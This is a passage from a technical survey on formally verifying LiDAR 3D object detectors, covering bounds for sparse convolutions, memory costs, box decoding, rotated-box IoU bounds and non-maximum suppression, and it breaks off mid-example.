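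The printed rule for max pooling is unsound when no single input dominates, because it bounds the maximum from above by the input with the largest upper bound. With x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.5, 0.9], the rule gives max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₁, which fails at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.9. If the code uses the constant upper bound, as DeepPoly does, the results may still be sound. For the complete PointNet with 64 points, five layers and average pooling, the smallest certified radius is 0.021, but an attack succeeded at 0.01. A sound certificate rules out successful attacks inside its radius, so these two figures contradict each other unless they measure different things. Anyone who wants to build on the tool should check its pooling code first.

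*PCV* (Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer, 2023) presents its algorithm as a verifier for PointNet, but it is an attack that computes no bounds, so it can only show that a network fails. It moves the points in the direction that increases the classifier's error, adds Gaussian noise, and measures accuracy on the result. With 1,024 points and ten classes, accuracy fell to 43.1% at ε = 0.20, and a run over seven values of ε took about 75 minutes. Sarker and colleagues had first tried two existing verifiers, Neurify and Marabou, through a common interface, but the interface supports only 2D convolutions and could not handle PointNet. Even a network without a grid can therefore need custom work before it runs in a standard tool.

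3DCertify and 3DVerifier had an easier task than certifying a voxel detector, chiefly because every cloud has a fixed number of points and all of them go into one pool, however they are displaced. There are no cell indices, empty cells or caps on points per cell to handle. Lorenz and colleagues centre and scale each cloud beforehand, so the network they bound doesn't have to recompute a mean. Average pooling is also exact for DeepPoly in this setting because it only multiplies by a constant 1/n, but it would not be exact in a cell with an uncertain count.

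VoxelNet's encoder adds a further complication because it attaches the pooled vector to each point's features before the second layer. Lorenz and colleagues handled the same structure in a version of PointNet that labels the parts of an object. DeepPoly could not process it, so they wrote new bounds for copying the pooled vector and joining it to the point features. With 64 points per object, they certified 95.6% of the correctly labelled points for rotations of up to 10 degrees. This suggests that VoxelNet's two-layer encoder is manageable once the set of points in each voxel is known.

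3DCertify's radii would also be hard to carry over. Scaling a 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m car to fit a sphere of radius 1 shrinks it by a factor of about 2.2, so a radius of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.2 cm. With 0.16 m pillars, a shift of that size could move 48% of uniformly placed points into another pillar. IBP training would probably help a voxel encoder as it helped PointNet, provided that the training bounds include the possible moves between cells. Training with a fixed assignment would not limit the encoder's response to a point alone in a cell, or the resulting jumps in the features when points cross cell walls.

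## Bounding sparse convolutions and the 2D backbone

PointPillars writes every pillar into a dense BEV image, so a verifier can pass the encoder's bounds straight to an ordinary 2D network. SECOND first runs 3D convolutions over the active sites, so its verifier has to handle sites that are active in some allowed scans and inactive in others.

### Sparse convolution as a masked dense convolution

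*3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten, 2017) defines both layer types that SECOND uses, ordinary and submanifold sparse convolution. With a filter three cells wide, one active site in a 3D grid becomes 27 after one ordinary layer and 125 after two, while submanifold layers leave the set of active sites unchanged.

A verifier can write both layers as a dense convolution followed by a mask. Let m(i) be 1 if site i is active and 0 if not, and let x(i) be its features, which are zero at inactive sites. The dense convolution computes z(j) = Σₖ Wₖ x(j + k), where k runs over the positions in the filter. Batch normalization with stored constants rescales each channel, which the weights Wₖ can absorb, and adds a constant t. The layer's output is

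y(j) = M(j) · (z(j) + t).

For a submanifold layer, M(j) = m(j). For an ordinary sparse layer, M(j) is the maximum of m over all sites under the filter.

If M is the same for every allowed scan, this formula is affine in x. IBP and linear relaxation then handle it like any other affine layer, and the relaxation is exact. The code of Graham and colleagues keeps a hash table of the active sites and a "rule book", a list of which input row contributes to which output row. If the active sites are fixed, the rule book is constant, and the layer reduces to matrix products and sums at fixed addresses.

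The mask has less effect in an ordinary sparse layer than in a submanifold one. When M(j) = 0 in an ordinary layer, every input under the filter is zero, so z(j) = 0. The output is therefore y(j) = z(j) + t·M(j), where the mask multiplies only the constant t. If t = 0, the layer equals a dense convolution, so any sound bound for the dense layer is valid. In a submanifold layer, z(j) can be far from zero at an inactive site if its neighbours are active.

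A verifier also has to use the same rule as the code for deciding which sites are active. Graham and colleagues call an input site active if any of its features is non-zero, and they mention dropping sites whose features are close to zero. Under that rule, a voxel that contains a point is inactive if the encoder's ReLUs output only zeros for it. Code that takes the active sites from the list of occupied voxels would still treat that voxel as active.

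### A possibly active site

For example, a 1D layer could have the kernel (1, −2, 1) and no constant t. The left neighbour has value 3 and the right neighbour has value 2. The middle site may be active, and if so its value a lies in [1, 2]. The output there is 3 − 2a + 2 = 5 − 2a, which lies in [1, 3].

| Layer | Output if the middle site is inactive | Output if it is active | Smallest sound interval |
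|---|---|---|---|
| Submanifold | 0 | [1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| Ordinary sparse | 5 | [1, 3] | [1, 5] |

Exporting the network as a dense one would give the middle site the interval [0, 2], to cover both cases, and the output bound 5 − 2·[0, 2] = [1, 5]. This bound is correct for the ordinary sparse layer but unsound for the submanifold layer, whose true output is 0 whenever the site is inactive. A ReLU doesn't fix this, since it leaves [1, 5] unchanged. Conversely, using [0, 3] for an ordinary layer is unsound because it misses the output 5.

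A sound rule for submanifold layers computes the output as if the site were active, then widens the interval to include 0 if the site is only possibly active. The centre keeps its active-case interval, here [1, 2], and each possibly active neighbour contributes an interval that includes 0. If the verifier stored only the widened interval [0, 2] for the centre, the rule would give [0, 5], which is sound but looser than [0, 3]. The verifier should therefore store the active-case interval and the occupancy state separately, and widen the interval only when another site reads it.

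The bound computation should add the constant t before applying the mask. With t = 0.5, the submanifold output is 0 or lies in [1.5, 3.5], so the sound interval is [0, 3.5]. Code that applies the mask first and then adds the constant would get [0.5, 3.5], which excludes 0. In *Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks*, Graham and van der Maaten (2017) call the common feature vector of all inactive sites the ground state. It is often non-zero in a dense network with a bias, and their sparse layers replace it with zero. In a test on handwritten characters, the dense version had a 4.15% error rate and the ordinary sparse version 4.11%. The choice barely affected accuracy in that test, but a certificate has to describe the version that runs in the vehicle.

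Linear bounds can carry the mask as a variable M between 0 and 1, tied to the relaxed variables that assign points to cells. For a given cell, M is at least as large as each point's share in the cell and at most the sum of these shares. If v is the output for the active case and lies in [l, u], the product M·v satisfies

l·M ≤ M·v ≤ u·M and v − u(1 − M) ≤ M·v ≤ v − l(1 − M).

These are the standard product bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN uses. In the example they give M ≤ y ≤ 3M, so the output goes to 0 as the mask does. Submanifold layers at the same resolution have the same active sites, so they can share one mask variable per site.

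### Depth, strides and pooling

Uncertainty about which sites are active spreads quickly through ordinary sparse layers. An isolated point near a voxel boundary may fall in either of two adjacent voxels, so each voxel is possibly occupied, but one of them always holds the point. The table shows how many sites of a 3D grid a verifier would mark as possibly active after several layers with filters three cells wide.

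| Layers | Ordinary sparse, one state per cell | Ordinary sparse, tracking the point | Submanifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 392 | 98 | 2 |

If the verifier tracks only one state per cell, it has two possibly occupied voxels and must mark every output site they can reach as possibly active. Checking each point gives a tighter result, because an output site is certainly active if all the cells that a single point can reach lie under the site's filter. This test shows that half of the 36 sites after the first layer and three quarters of the 392 after the third are certainly active. It requires one more pass over the points and matters only for layers with a bias or batch normalization, since the mask has no effect in other layers.

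In submanifold layers the set of possibly active sites doesn't grow, but the values at nearby sites become uncertain. A possibly active site affects its active neighbours in the next layer, and they affect their own neighbours in the layer after that. An isolated site affects no other sites. Graham and colleagues point out that separate groups of active sites don't influence each other until a strided or pooling layer brings them together. A point that enters a one-cell gap between two groups can connect them earlier, and the masked formula covers this case unchanged.

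A layer with filter size 2 and stride 2 combines each 2 × 2 × 2 block of cells into one site, which is active if any cell in the block is. The active sites are therefore the same as if the points had been sorted into a grid twice as coarse. With 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 m voxels and a radius of 2 cm, the share of uniformly placed points that can change site falls from 71% to 42% after one such layer, 23% after two and 12% after three. The features stay uncertain even when the coarse site is certainly active, because the layer applies different weights to the eight cells of the block. With filter size 3 and stride 2, neighbouring blocks overlap, so one uncertain cell can affect up to eight output sites.

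Pooling is simpler to bound. The sparse max pooling of Graham and colleagues takes the maximum of the active inputs and the zero vector, so inactive inputs never change the result. Their average pooling divides by the filter size instead of the number of active inputs, so it is affine even when the active sites are uncertain.

### The BEV image and the 2D backbone

After the last sparse layer, the detector writes each active site's features into a dense array, fills the rest with zeros and stacks the remaining height levels along the channel dimension. If the active sites are known, this step is affine. Otherwise, the verifier copies the bounds of sites that are certainly active, widens the bounds of possibly active sites to include 0, and sets both bounds to 0 everywhere else.

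The 2D backbone operates on every location, so its batch normalization adds a constant to empty cells too. Bound propagation must therefore mask batch normalization before the conversion to a dense BEV image, but not after it. Once the bounds on the BEV image are sound, standard methods for convolutional networks apply, and the remaining problems are loose bounds and heavy computation.

IBP's bounds get looser with depth. A single convolution with the kernel (1, −2, 1) makes an interval four times as wide when all inputs are equally uncertain. The longest path through the three blocks of PointPillars has 16 convolutions, so a factor of only 2 per layer would make an interval 65,536 times as wide if no ReLU clipped it. IBP alone is therefore unlikely to certify a detection at a useful radius on a network without special training. Linear relaxation is tighter but needs much more memory.

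### How much memory the bounds take

IBP stores two numbers per activation and takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. The BEV image in PointPillars has 64 × 500 × 440 ≈ 14 million values, and the network's three convolution blocks have about 30 million activations. At 4 bytes per number, the bounds for all three blocks take 0.24 GB.

In voxel detectors, the 3D grid is the larger use of memory. Storing a lower and an upper bound for each of the 128 × 10 × 400 × 352 values in VoxelNet's dense array takes 1.4 GB. CenterPoint's Waymo grid of 1504 × 1504 × 40 cells takes 0.72 GB per channel, or 11.6 GB for 16 channels. A verifier that stores only the certainly and possibly active sites needs much less. Suppose a KITTI scan occupies 8,000 voxels and the points in each could together reach all 26 neighbours. The bounds then cover at most 216,000 sites, which take 0.22 GB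 with 128 channels. Graham and van der Maaten measured a comparable reduction in activations in a character classifier, from 233,000 with dense layers to 133,000 with ordinary sparse layers and 41,000 with submanifold layers.

CROWN's backward pass keeps a coefficient for every pair of a neuron it is bounding and a neuron in the layer it has reached. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes these coefficients as an nₖ × nₗ matrix, where nₖ and nₗ are the numbers of neurons in the two layers. For one anchor, the final pass needs only eight rows, one for the class score and seven for the offsets. The lower and upper coefficients of these rows on the BEV image take 0.9 GB.

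The intermediate layers are the difficult part, because a verifier needs bounds on the input to every ReLU before it can compute linear bounds on the output. The tightest input bounds come from a separate backward pass for each layer, with one row per neuron. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes two ways to reduce this work. The verifier can run IBP first and compute rows only for neurons whose input could be either positive or negative, because the linear bounds for all other neurons are already exact. It can also skip the intermediate backward passes and use the IBP bounds instead, which takes much less computation but gives looser bounds.

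A convolution's coefficients are zero outside a small area, so a verifier that stores them all wastes most of its memory. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes software that writes each convolution out as a full matrix, which works for 32 × 32 images but can need a lot of memory for larger ones. For the first convolution of PointPillars, this matrix would take up 198 TB, although the filter has only 36,864 weights. alpha-beta-CROWN has a convolution mode setting for bound propagation, which MathWorks documents for its MATLAB interface. In "patches" mode, the verifier stores only the coefficients inside each neuron's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it.

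*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) states that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB for YOLO, an image detector, with inputs of 640 × 640 × 3. This figure matches the size of a full backward matrix. The image has 1.23 million input values, so at 4 bytes per coefficient, 5,000 GB would hold about a million rows, one for each neuron of a large layer. The figure can't refer to IBP, which would need hundreds of billions of activations to use that much memory. It therefore describes backward bounds that make no use of locality, and it doesn't rule out IBP, a final backward pass on top of IBP bounds, or a calculation limited to one object.

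Adding graphics cards helps to a limited extent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) tests two ways of spreading CROWN over several cards. Splitting both the weights and the coefficient matrices over two cards roughly halved peak memory but loosened the bounds, because IBP had to replace some intermediate CROWN bounds. Splitting only the weights left the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide fully connected networks. The second method would hardly help PointPillars, because the roughly 4.2 million weights in its three blocks take up only about 17 MB. When the verifier also optimized the slopes of the ReLU lines and split the problem into cases, the slopes took up the most memory.

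### Bounding one object at a time

The property to certify concerns a single object, and most of the scan cannot influence its detection. For PointPillars, the receptive field can be computed from the layer sizes. A convolution with a filter of size 3 widens the field by twice the spacing of its input cells. In the three blocks, this spacing is respectively 1, 2 and 4 pillars at the first convolution, and 2, 4 and 8 pillars at the later convolutions.

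| After block | Calculation | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 layers) | 1 + 2 + 3 × 4 | 15 pillars |
| 2 (6 layers) | 15 + 4 + 5 × 8 | 59 pillars |
| 3 (6 layers) | 59 + 8 + 5 × 16 | 147 pillars |

If the upsampling filters are no larger than their strides and the head uses 1 × 1 filters, one output location depends on 147 × 147 pillars, an area of 23.5 × 23.5 m or about 10% of the grid. It depends on an even smaller share of the neurons in deeper layers, and in total the three blocks contribute 1.9 million activations instead of 30 million. Leaving out the rest does not change the bound, because everything outside the area has a coefficient of zero.

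The table compares the memory needed for the whole scan with the memory needed for one output location. Each entry includes both lower and upper bounds, stored as 4-byte numbers.

| What the verifier stores | Whole scan | One output location |
|---|---|---|
| IBP bounds for the three blocks | 0.24 GB | 0.016 GB |
| Final backward pass for eight outputs, at the BEV image | 0.9 GB | 0.09 GB |
| Backward pass for all neurons in block 2's last layer, local coefficients | 3,100 GB | 121 GB |
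| The same pass with a full matrix | 198,000 GB | 750 GB |

The rows are independent, so the verifier can process the 121 GB in batches. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest graphics card available to entrants had 24 GB. A card of that size needs at least six batches, or fewer if IBP already settles the sign of many neurons. Full backward bounds are therefore slow but possible for one object, though infeasible for the whole scan on such hardware.

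The area has to be somewhat larger, because NMS compares the chosen box with boxes from nearby anchors. A block of 20 × 20 output locations covers 6.4 × 6.4 m. If its edges line up with the coarsest cells, it depends on 179 × 179 pillars, about 15% of the grid. The verifier must cut out the area along multiples of 8 pillars, or the strided layers will sample different cells than in the full scan. It must also discard the outputs near the edge of the cutout, which are computed partly from padding zeros instead of the real scene.

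PointPillars randomly samples pillars when a scan exceeds its pillar limit, so an added point 50 m away from the car can make it drop one of the car's pillars. Restricting the calculation to the receptive field is therefore sound only after a proof that no allowed scan exceeds the limit.

If the perturbation set moves only the object's own points, as a rigid motion does, the verifier can skip more work. Neurons that those points cannot affect are constant, so their intervals have zero width and they need no rows. The verifier only has to bound neurons that the moving points can affect and that the chosen outputs depend on.

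### What current verifiers support

auto_LiRPA is the library that computes the bounds inside alpha-beta-CROWN. For the operators that alpha-beta-CROWN supports, Li and colleagues list 2D and transposed convolutions, matrix products, elementwise multiplication, maxima, concatenation, slicing and gather, which reads values from given addresses. The list has no scatter, the operation that writes values to given addresses, and no 3D or sparse convolution. It covers only some of the operators, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the tool lacks it. The developers' own description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues mentions convolutional, pooling, residual and recurrent layers and Transformers, but not sparse layers. Luna, a C++ tool by LeCates and Wu, supports convolution, batch normalization, ReLU, addition, gather and slicing. It lacks the multiplication that an uncertain mask needs.

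If a verifier does not support scatter, a gather can replace it. To build the BEV image, the verifier appends a row of zeros to the list of pillar features, and each cell of the image reads either its pillar's row or the row of zeros. A sparse convolution works the same way. For each position in the filter, every output site reads one input row, multiplies it by that position's weights and adds the result to its sum. The gather addresses are constants if the verifier includes every site that could be active in some allowed scan. Elementwise multiplication then applies the masks, and a maximum over the neighbours' masks gives the output masks of ordinary sparse layers. All of these operations are on Li and colleagues' list. The resulting graph also covers the uncertain case, but nobody appears to have published such a conversion for a LiDAR detector.

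The alternative is to add a new operator. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, the user wraps the operation in a PyTorch function that the library can parse, writes a class that computes its bounds, and registers that class under the operator's name. The bound class for a scatter with fixed addresses would be short. The documentation of boundlab, another bound-propagation library, describes a similar case, in which the backward pass through an indexing operation writes each coefficient to its original position in an array of zeros and adds up the values that share a position. A masked submanifold layer would need more care, because a mistake in its bound class, such as the missing zero in [1, 5], would make every certificate from the tool unsound without raising an error.

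Rounding errors remain even when a bound class is correct. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other state-of-the-art verifiers, uses floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding. A single bound for a large detector sums millions of terms, and a certificate that passes by a margin close to the rounding error should not count as a proof.

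## From head outputs to bounded boxes: anchors, centre heatmaps and overlap

After the backbone, a verifier has an interval for every number that the detection head outputs. It must decode these intervals into a box in metres and then bound the box's IoU with the true box.

### Anchor matching happens only in training

During training, a matching rule determines which anchors should be trained to detect an object. At inference there are no true boxes to match, and an anchor is just a set of constants in the decoding formulas.

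For cars, Zhou and Tuzel compare each anchor's preset box with the true boxes in the ground plane. An anchor is positive if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.6 or is the highest of any anchor for that box. It is negative if its IoU with every true box is below 0.45, and the loss ignores the remaining anchors. Lang and colleagues use the same thresholds in PointPillars, whose output locations are 0.32 m apart. A car that has the anchor's size and orientation and is centred on an output location therefore has nine positive anchors, with seven in a row along its length and one on each side of the middle anchor.

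These nine are the natural outputs to certify, because training raised their scores. But the 0.6 threshold applies to the preset box, and an anchor 0.96 m from the car's centre can still predict the car's box exactly. A verifier should therefore rank the anchors by their scores and predicted boxes on the unaltered scan. Proving a property of one chosen anchor still doesn't certify the whole detector. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado et al., 2026) points out this limit in the verification competition's object detection queries, which target specific anchors and classes.

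Matching also complicates certified training, which puts the bounds into the loss, because the matching rule is a step function of the true box's position. An anchor 0.32 m to the side of a car has an IoU of 0.67 with it, but if the car moves 8 cm further away, the IoU falls to 0.6 and the loss ignores the anchor. Training on bounds over a range of car positions therefore has to either fix the matching beforehand or require a detection only from anchors that stay positive over the whole range.

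### Decoding an anchor's outputs

The anchor head outputs seven offsets, which the detector decodes as follows:

x = xₐ + dₐ·Δx, y = yₐ + dₐ·Δy, z = zₐ + hₐ·Δz,

l = lₐ·exp(Δl), w = wₐ·exp(Δw), h = hₐ·exp(Δh),

θ = θₐ + Δθ.

Each of the first six decoded values depends only on its own offset and increases with it, so decoding the endpoints of the offset's interval gives exact bounds on that value.

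The 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m car anchor of PointPillars has a diagonal dₐ of about 4.2 m. If every offset lies within ±0.05, the decoded ranges are:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Centre x and y | ±0.21 m |
| Centre z | ±0.075 m |
| Length | 3.71 to 4.10 m |
| Width | 1.52 to 1.68 m |
| Height | 1.43 to 1.58 m |
| Heading | ±0.05 rad (2.9°) |

The anchor's diagonal scales both horizontal offsets, so the same error matters more across the car's width than along its length. A shift of 0.21 m is 5% of the length but 13% of the width.

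A sigmoid class score also needs no relaxation, because the sigmoid is increasing. A score above 0.3 is equivalent to a raw output above ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85, so the verifier can check the raw output directly.

SECOND's sine loss lets Δθ settle on either of two opposite headings, and the direction classifier then decides whether the decoder adds π. If the intervals of the two direction scores overlap, both headings are possible. Rotating a box by π doesn't change the space it covers, so a certificate for the IoU property can leave out the direction classifier. A property that includes the heading, for instance because the vehicle uses it to predict where a detected car will go, needs a proof that one direction score always exceeds the other.

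Angles also wrap around. The interval [3.10, 3.20] rad is narrow, but code that normalizes headings to the range from −π to π maps one end to 3.10 and the other to −3.08. A verifier that bounds the normalized value gets almost the full circle, so it should compute the interval before normalization. Lang and colleagues write the training target for the heading as sin(θ − θₐ), while widely used code adds the raw output to θₐ as an angle, so the certificate has to follow the deployed decoder.

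### Decoding a CenterPoint heatmap

CenterPoint has no anchors, but the cell (i, j) in which it finds a peak plays a similar part. With output cells of width c, the decoder computes

x = x₀ + c·(i + Δx), y = y₀ + c·(j + Δy), l = exp(l′), θ = atan2(p, q),

where l′ is the predicted log-length and p and q are the predicted sine and cosine. Width and height work like length, and the network outputs z directly. For a fixed cell, position and size increase with their outputs, as they do for an anchor. The scale differs, though. If the network downsamples 0.1 m voxels eightfold, c is 0.8 m and ±0.05 in Δx is only ±4 cm.

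The intervals for p and q form a rectangle in the plane. If it excludes the origin, the extreme headings occur at its corners. With p = 0 ± 0.05 and q = 1 ± 0.05, the heading lies within ±3.0°. The network need not output a vector of length 1, and with the same p and q = 0.3 ± 0.05 the range grows to ±11.3°. If the rectangle contains the origin, every heading is possible.

Choosing the cell is the discontinuous part. A cell is certainly a peak if its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of its eight neighbours. This test often fails when a car's centre lies near a cell wall, because two neighbouring cells then have similar values. Suppose their raw outputs lie in [1.0, 1.6] and [0.9, 1.4], and every other cell that touches either of them stays below 0.8. Either cell may be the higher one, and the higher one is always a peak because its output is at least 1.0. The proof then has to show that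 both cells decode to good boxes. (If the code requires a peak to exceed its neighbours strictly, an exact tie would remove both cells.) Brückner and colleagues use a similar rule for image detectors with one object. They keep every box whose score has an upper bound above the largest lower bound on any box's score, and require all the boxes they keep to be correct.

When the peak moves from cell i to cell i + 1, the offset Δx drops by about 1, so the decoded position hardly changes. Bounding the cell index and the offset independently would lose this relation and give a position range about two cells wider than the true one, so the verifier should decode each candidate cell separately.

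Many implementations also keep only the K highest cells, often 500, and some skip the peak test and leave the duplicates to NMS. A cell is certainly selected if fewer than K other cells have upper bounds at or above its lower bound. Checking this requires upper bounds on the scores of all other cells in the scan, not just those around one car, and loose IBP bounds may put K or more of them at or above that lower bound.

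### Overlap of boxes with the same heading

Overlap is easiest to bound when the predicted box, seen from above, has sides parallel to those of the true box. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, study parallel-sided boxes for cameras that locate a runway during landing. Their method, later published as VerifIoU, starts from an interval for each of the four sides of the predicted box and offers two ways to bound the IoU.

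The vanilla method replaces each operation in the IoU formula (maximum, minimum, product, division) with its interval version. The resulting bounds are sound but loose, because the method bounds the intersection separately in the numerator and the denominator. The printed formula also adds the intersection in the denominator instead of subtracting it, so anyone who reimplements the method should derive the bounds again.

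The IoU never increases when one side of the predicted box moves away from the corresponding side of the true box. The optimal method therefore finds the largest IoU by placing every side as close to its target as its interval allows. The smallest IoU occurs at one of the 16 combinations of interval endpoints, or is 0 if the intervals allow the box to collapse. Both bounds are exact for the given side intervals.

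Cohen and colleagues tested both methods on a small convolutional network that outputs the four coordinates directly, using 40 synthetic images of one airport. The table shows the share of boxes for which they could prove an IoU of at least 0.5 under white noise.

| Bounds on the network | Bounds on the IoU | Noise 0.0004 | Noise 0.0006 | Noise 0.0008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | Vanilla | 25.0% | 2.8% | 0% |
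| CROWN | Optimal | 97.2% | 75.0% | 27.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | Vanilla | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | Optimal | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

CROWN-IBP uses IBP bounds for the inner layers. With plain IBP, neither method certified any box. Better IoU arithmetic therefore helps greatly when the network bounds are already tight, but it cannot make up for loose ones. The IoU arithmetic takes little time compared with bounding the network.

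Side intervals allow impossible boxes when the head predicts a centre and a size. In the car example, the front and rear ends can each move by ±0.31 m. Taken separately, these ranges allow lengths from 3.29 to 4.52 m, although the decoded length lies between 3.71 and 4.10 m. Brückner and colleagues avoid this by minimizing the IoU directly over the centre and size intervals. This works because the decoding functions are strictly monotone, so a box of offsets corresponds exactly to a box of centres and sizes. The extreme IoU values lie among 13 candidate points per axis, or 169 combinations. They derived the method for the image detectors SSD and YOLO, but SSD's formulas have the same form as VoxelNet's, so it carries over as long as the headings agree.

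These are the lower bounds on the IoU in the car example, where the true box equals the anchor's preset box and the heading is fixed at 0.

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Side intervals, vanilla | 0.30 |
| Side intervals, optimal | 0.58 |
| Centre and size intervals, optimal | 0.69 |

The last figure is the true minimum. On an SSD network with 11 million parameters, Brückner and colleagues found that their IoU intervals were more than 50% narrower than those from optimal side intervals. This hardly sped up complete verification, however. For brightness changes of up to 0.05, the number of branches fell from 1,236 to 1,192, but the mean time rose from 390 to 405 seconds because each bound took longer to compute. Tighter IoU bounds matter more for a LiDAR detector, where a verifier can explore few branches relative to the number of points that can move.

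### Rotated 3D boxes

LiDAR boxes also have a heading, and the IoU of two rotated rectangles has no simple formula. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on this IoU. It obtains an interval for each of a box's seven parameters by adding random noise to the input, but the bound is valid for intervals from any source.

Let the true box have length L, width W, height H and volume V, and let G be its rectangular footprint on the ground. The predicted box has length in [l₋, l₊], width in [w₋, w₊] and height in [h₋, h₊]. The proof has four steps.

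1. At a fixed centre and heading, a larger predicted box never makes the intersection or the union smaller. The smallest size therefore gives a lower bound on the intersection, and the largest size gives an upper bound on the union.
2. The vertical overlap of two boxes with heights H and h, whose centres differ in height by δ, is the smallest of H, h and (H + h)/2 − δ, or 0 if that is negative. The largest possible δ gives the smallest overlap. Let e₋ be the result for height h₋, and e₊ the result for h₊.
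3. On the ground, the overlap equals the area of the predicted rectangle minus the part outside G. To bound that part, the proof finds the range of x and y for each corner over all allowed centres and headings. This gives four small rectangles, and their convex hull Q contains the predicted rectangle in every allowed position. The overlap is therefore at least l·w minus the area of Q outside G.
4. The proof computes Q₋ for the smallest size and Q₊ for the largest. Writing |Q∖G| for the area of Q outside G, the bound is

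IoU ≥ e₋·(l₋w₋ − |Q₋∖G|) / (V + l₊w₊h₊ − e₊·(l₊w₊ − |Q₊∖G|)).

Two intermediate lines of the published proof have a minimum where they need a maximum, but the final bound is correct.

In the car example, with all seven offsets within ±0.05, the hull Q₋ is a rectangle of 4.20 × 2.13 m, of which 2.70 m² lies outside the true box. The smallest predicted rectangle has an area of 5.65 m², so the guaranteed overlap is 2.95 m², while the true minimum is 4.85 m². For the largest size, the guaranteed overlap is 2.53 m². With e₋ = 1.39 m and e₊ = 1.46 m, the lower bound on the 3D IoU is 4.09/16.54 ≈ 0.25, while the true minimum is about 0.63.

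The table shows where the loss comes from. In each row, only some of the offsets vary by ±0.05, and the others are fixed at 0. The last column is for a tighter bound described below.

| Offsets that vary | True minimum | Hull bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Size | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Heading | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| All seven | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

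Most of the loss comes from the position. A box that is too far left sticks out on the left and falls short on the right, but the hull sticks out on both sides, so the bound subtracts both strips. The same happens when the heading varies, because the hull includes the corners of boxes turned either way. For the size, the bound combines the intersection of the smallest box with the union of the largest, though no single box has both. These losses add up. For a shared threshold of 0.7, the car's IoU stays high enough if all offsets lie within about ±0.038 (±16 cm in position), but the hull bound can prove this only up to about ±0.014 (±6 cm).

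A few changes recover much of the loss. For a fixed size and heading, the overlap of two rectangles is smallest at one of the four corners of the position range, because the square root of the overlap area is a concave function of the shift (by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality). The verifier can therefore find the exact minimum by checking those four positions instead of using the hull. Turning an l × w rectangle about its centre by an angle δ changes its overlap with any fixed shape by at most δ·(l² + w²)/4, so the verifier can compute the overlap at the middle heading and subtract this amount. It can also split each of the three size ranges at the true size and take the worst of the eight cases. In the example, these changes raise the bound from 0.25 to 0.55 and prove an IoU of 0.7 up to about ±0.029. Splitting the heading range into slices would tighten the bound further.

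Huang and colleagues report that the certified IoU of all their models fell to 0 at a threshold of about 0.6 when the car rotated. Their smoothed intervals are partly responsible, but the example suggests that a bound tighter than the hull bound could certify more from the same intervals.

### Errors that the seven intervals cannot share

Even an exact IoU bound treats the seven offsets as independent, so it allows the car to be too far left, too short and turned the wrong way at once, whether or not any altered scan produces that combination. Results from a related task suggest that this can leave many cases unverified. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies networks that locate keypoints in images, using a joint specification for the keypoints. With one occluding object in the image and the loosest error limit, it verified 199 of 200 cases, against 95 for the baseline. At a stricter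 limit it verified 196 of 198, and the baseline none. The size of the gap may be different for boxes.

With linear relaxation, a verifier can keep part of the relation between offsets. CROWN can bound any weighted sum of outputs in one backward pass, so once the exponential is replaced with lines, it can directly bound a quantity such as the position of the car's front end. Eight such passes give lower and upper limits for all four sides of the box on the ground, and also show whether position and length errors tend to cancel.

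The relation matters most for rigid motions, because the true box moves too. Suppose the car shifts by up to 0.5 m in either direction and the detector follows it perfectly. The predicted and true centres each have an interval of ±0.5 m, so comparing the intervals alone cannot rule out boxes 1 m apart. The verifier should instead bound the difference between the two centres, which is easy with linear bounds because the true centre is a linear function of the shift. With plain intervals, the only remedy is to split the motion into small steps and compare the predictions for each step with that step's true box.

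## Bounding non-maximum suppression

Decoding gives the verifier an interval for the score and each dimension of every candidate box. NMS then decides which boxes the detector returns. Most verifiers for detectors stop before this step. *VerifIoU* (2024), the later version of Cohen and colleagues' work on IoU bounds, leaves NMS to future work. *LipSSD* (2026) still describes formal verification of detectors as limited in scope and not yet applicable to large models.

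### Where greedy NMS jumps

LiDAR detectors usually run NMS together with a few simple filters:

1. Discard every box whose score is below a cut-off.
2. If more than K boxes remain, keep the K with the highest scores.
3. Sort these boxes by score.
4. Keep the first box on the list and delete every other box of the same class whose IoU with it is at least a threshold η.
5. Go to the next box still on the list and repeat step 4 until the list ends.
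6. Limit the number of boxes returned.

For CenterPoint, *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) uses a score cut-off of 0.1 and a limit of 300 output boxes per scan.

The sort is discontinuous because only the order of the scores matters. If two overlapping boxes score 0.701 and 0.700, raising the lower score by 0.002 reverses which of them NMS deletes. The overlap test is also discontinuous, at the IoU threshold η. With η = 0.5, NMS keeps a box if its IoU with a higher-scoring box is 0.499 and deletes it if the IoU is 0.501.

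Deleting a box also affects which others are deleted, because a deleted box can no longer delete anything. For example, three boxes A, B and C, each 3.9 × 1.6 m, lie in a line with their centres at 0, 1.2 and 2.4 m. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 0.53 and the outer two have an IoU of 0.24, so with η = 0.5 only neighbours can delete each other.

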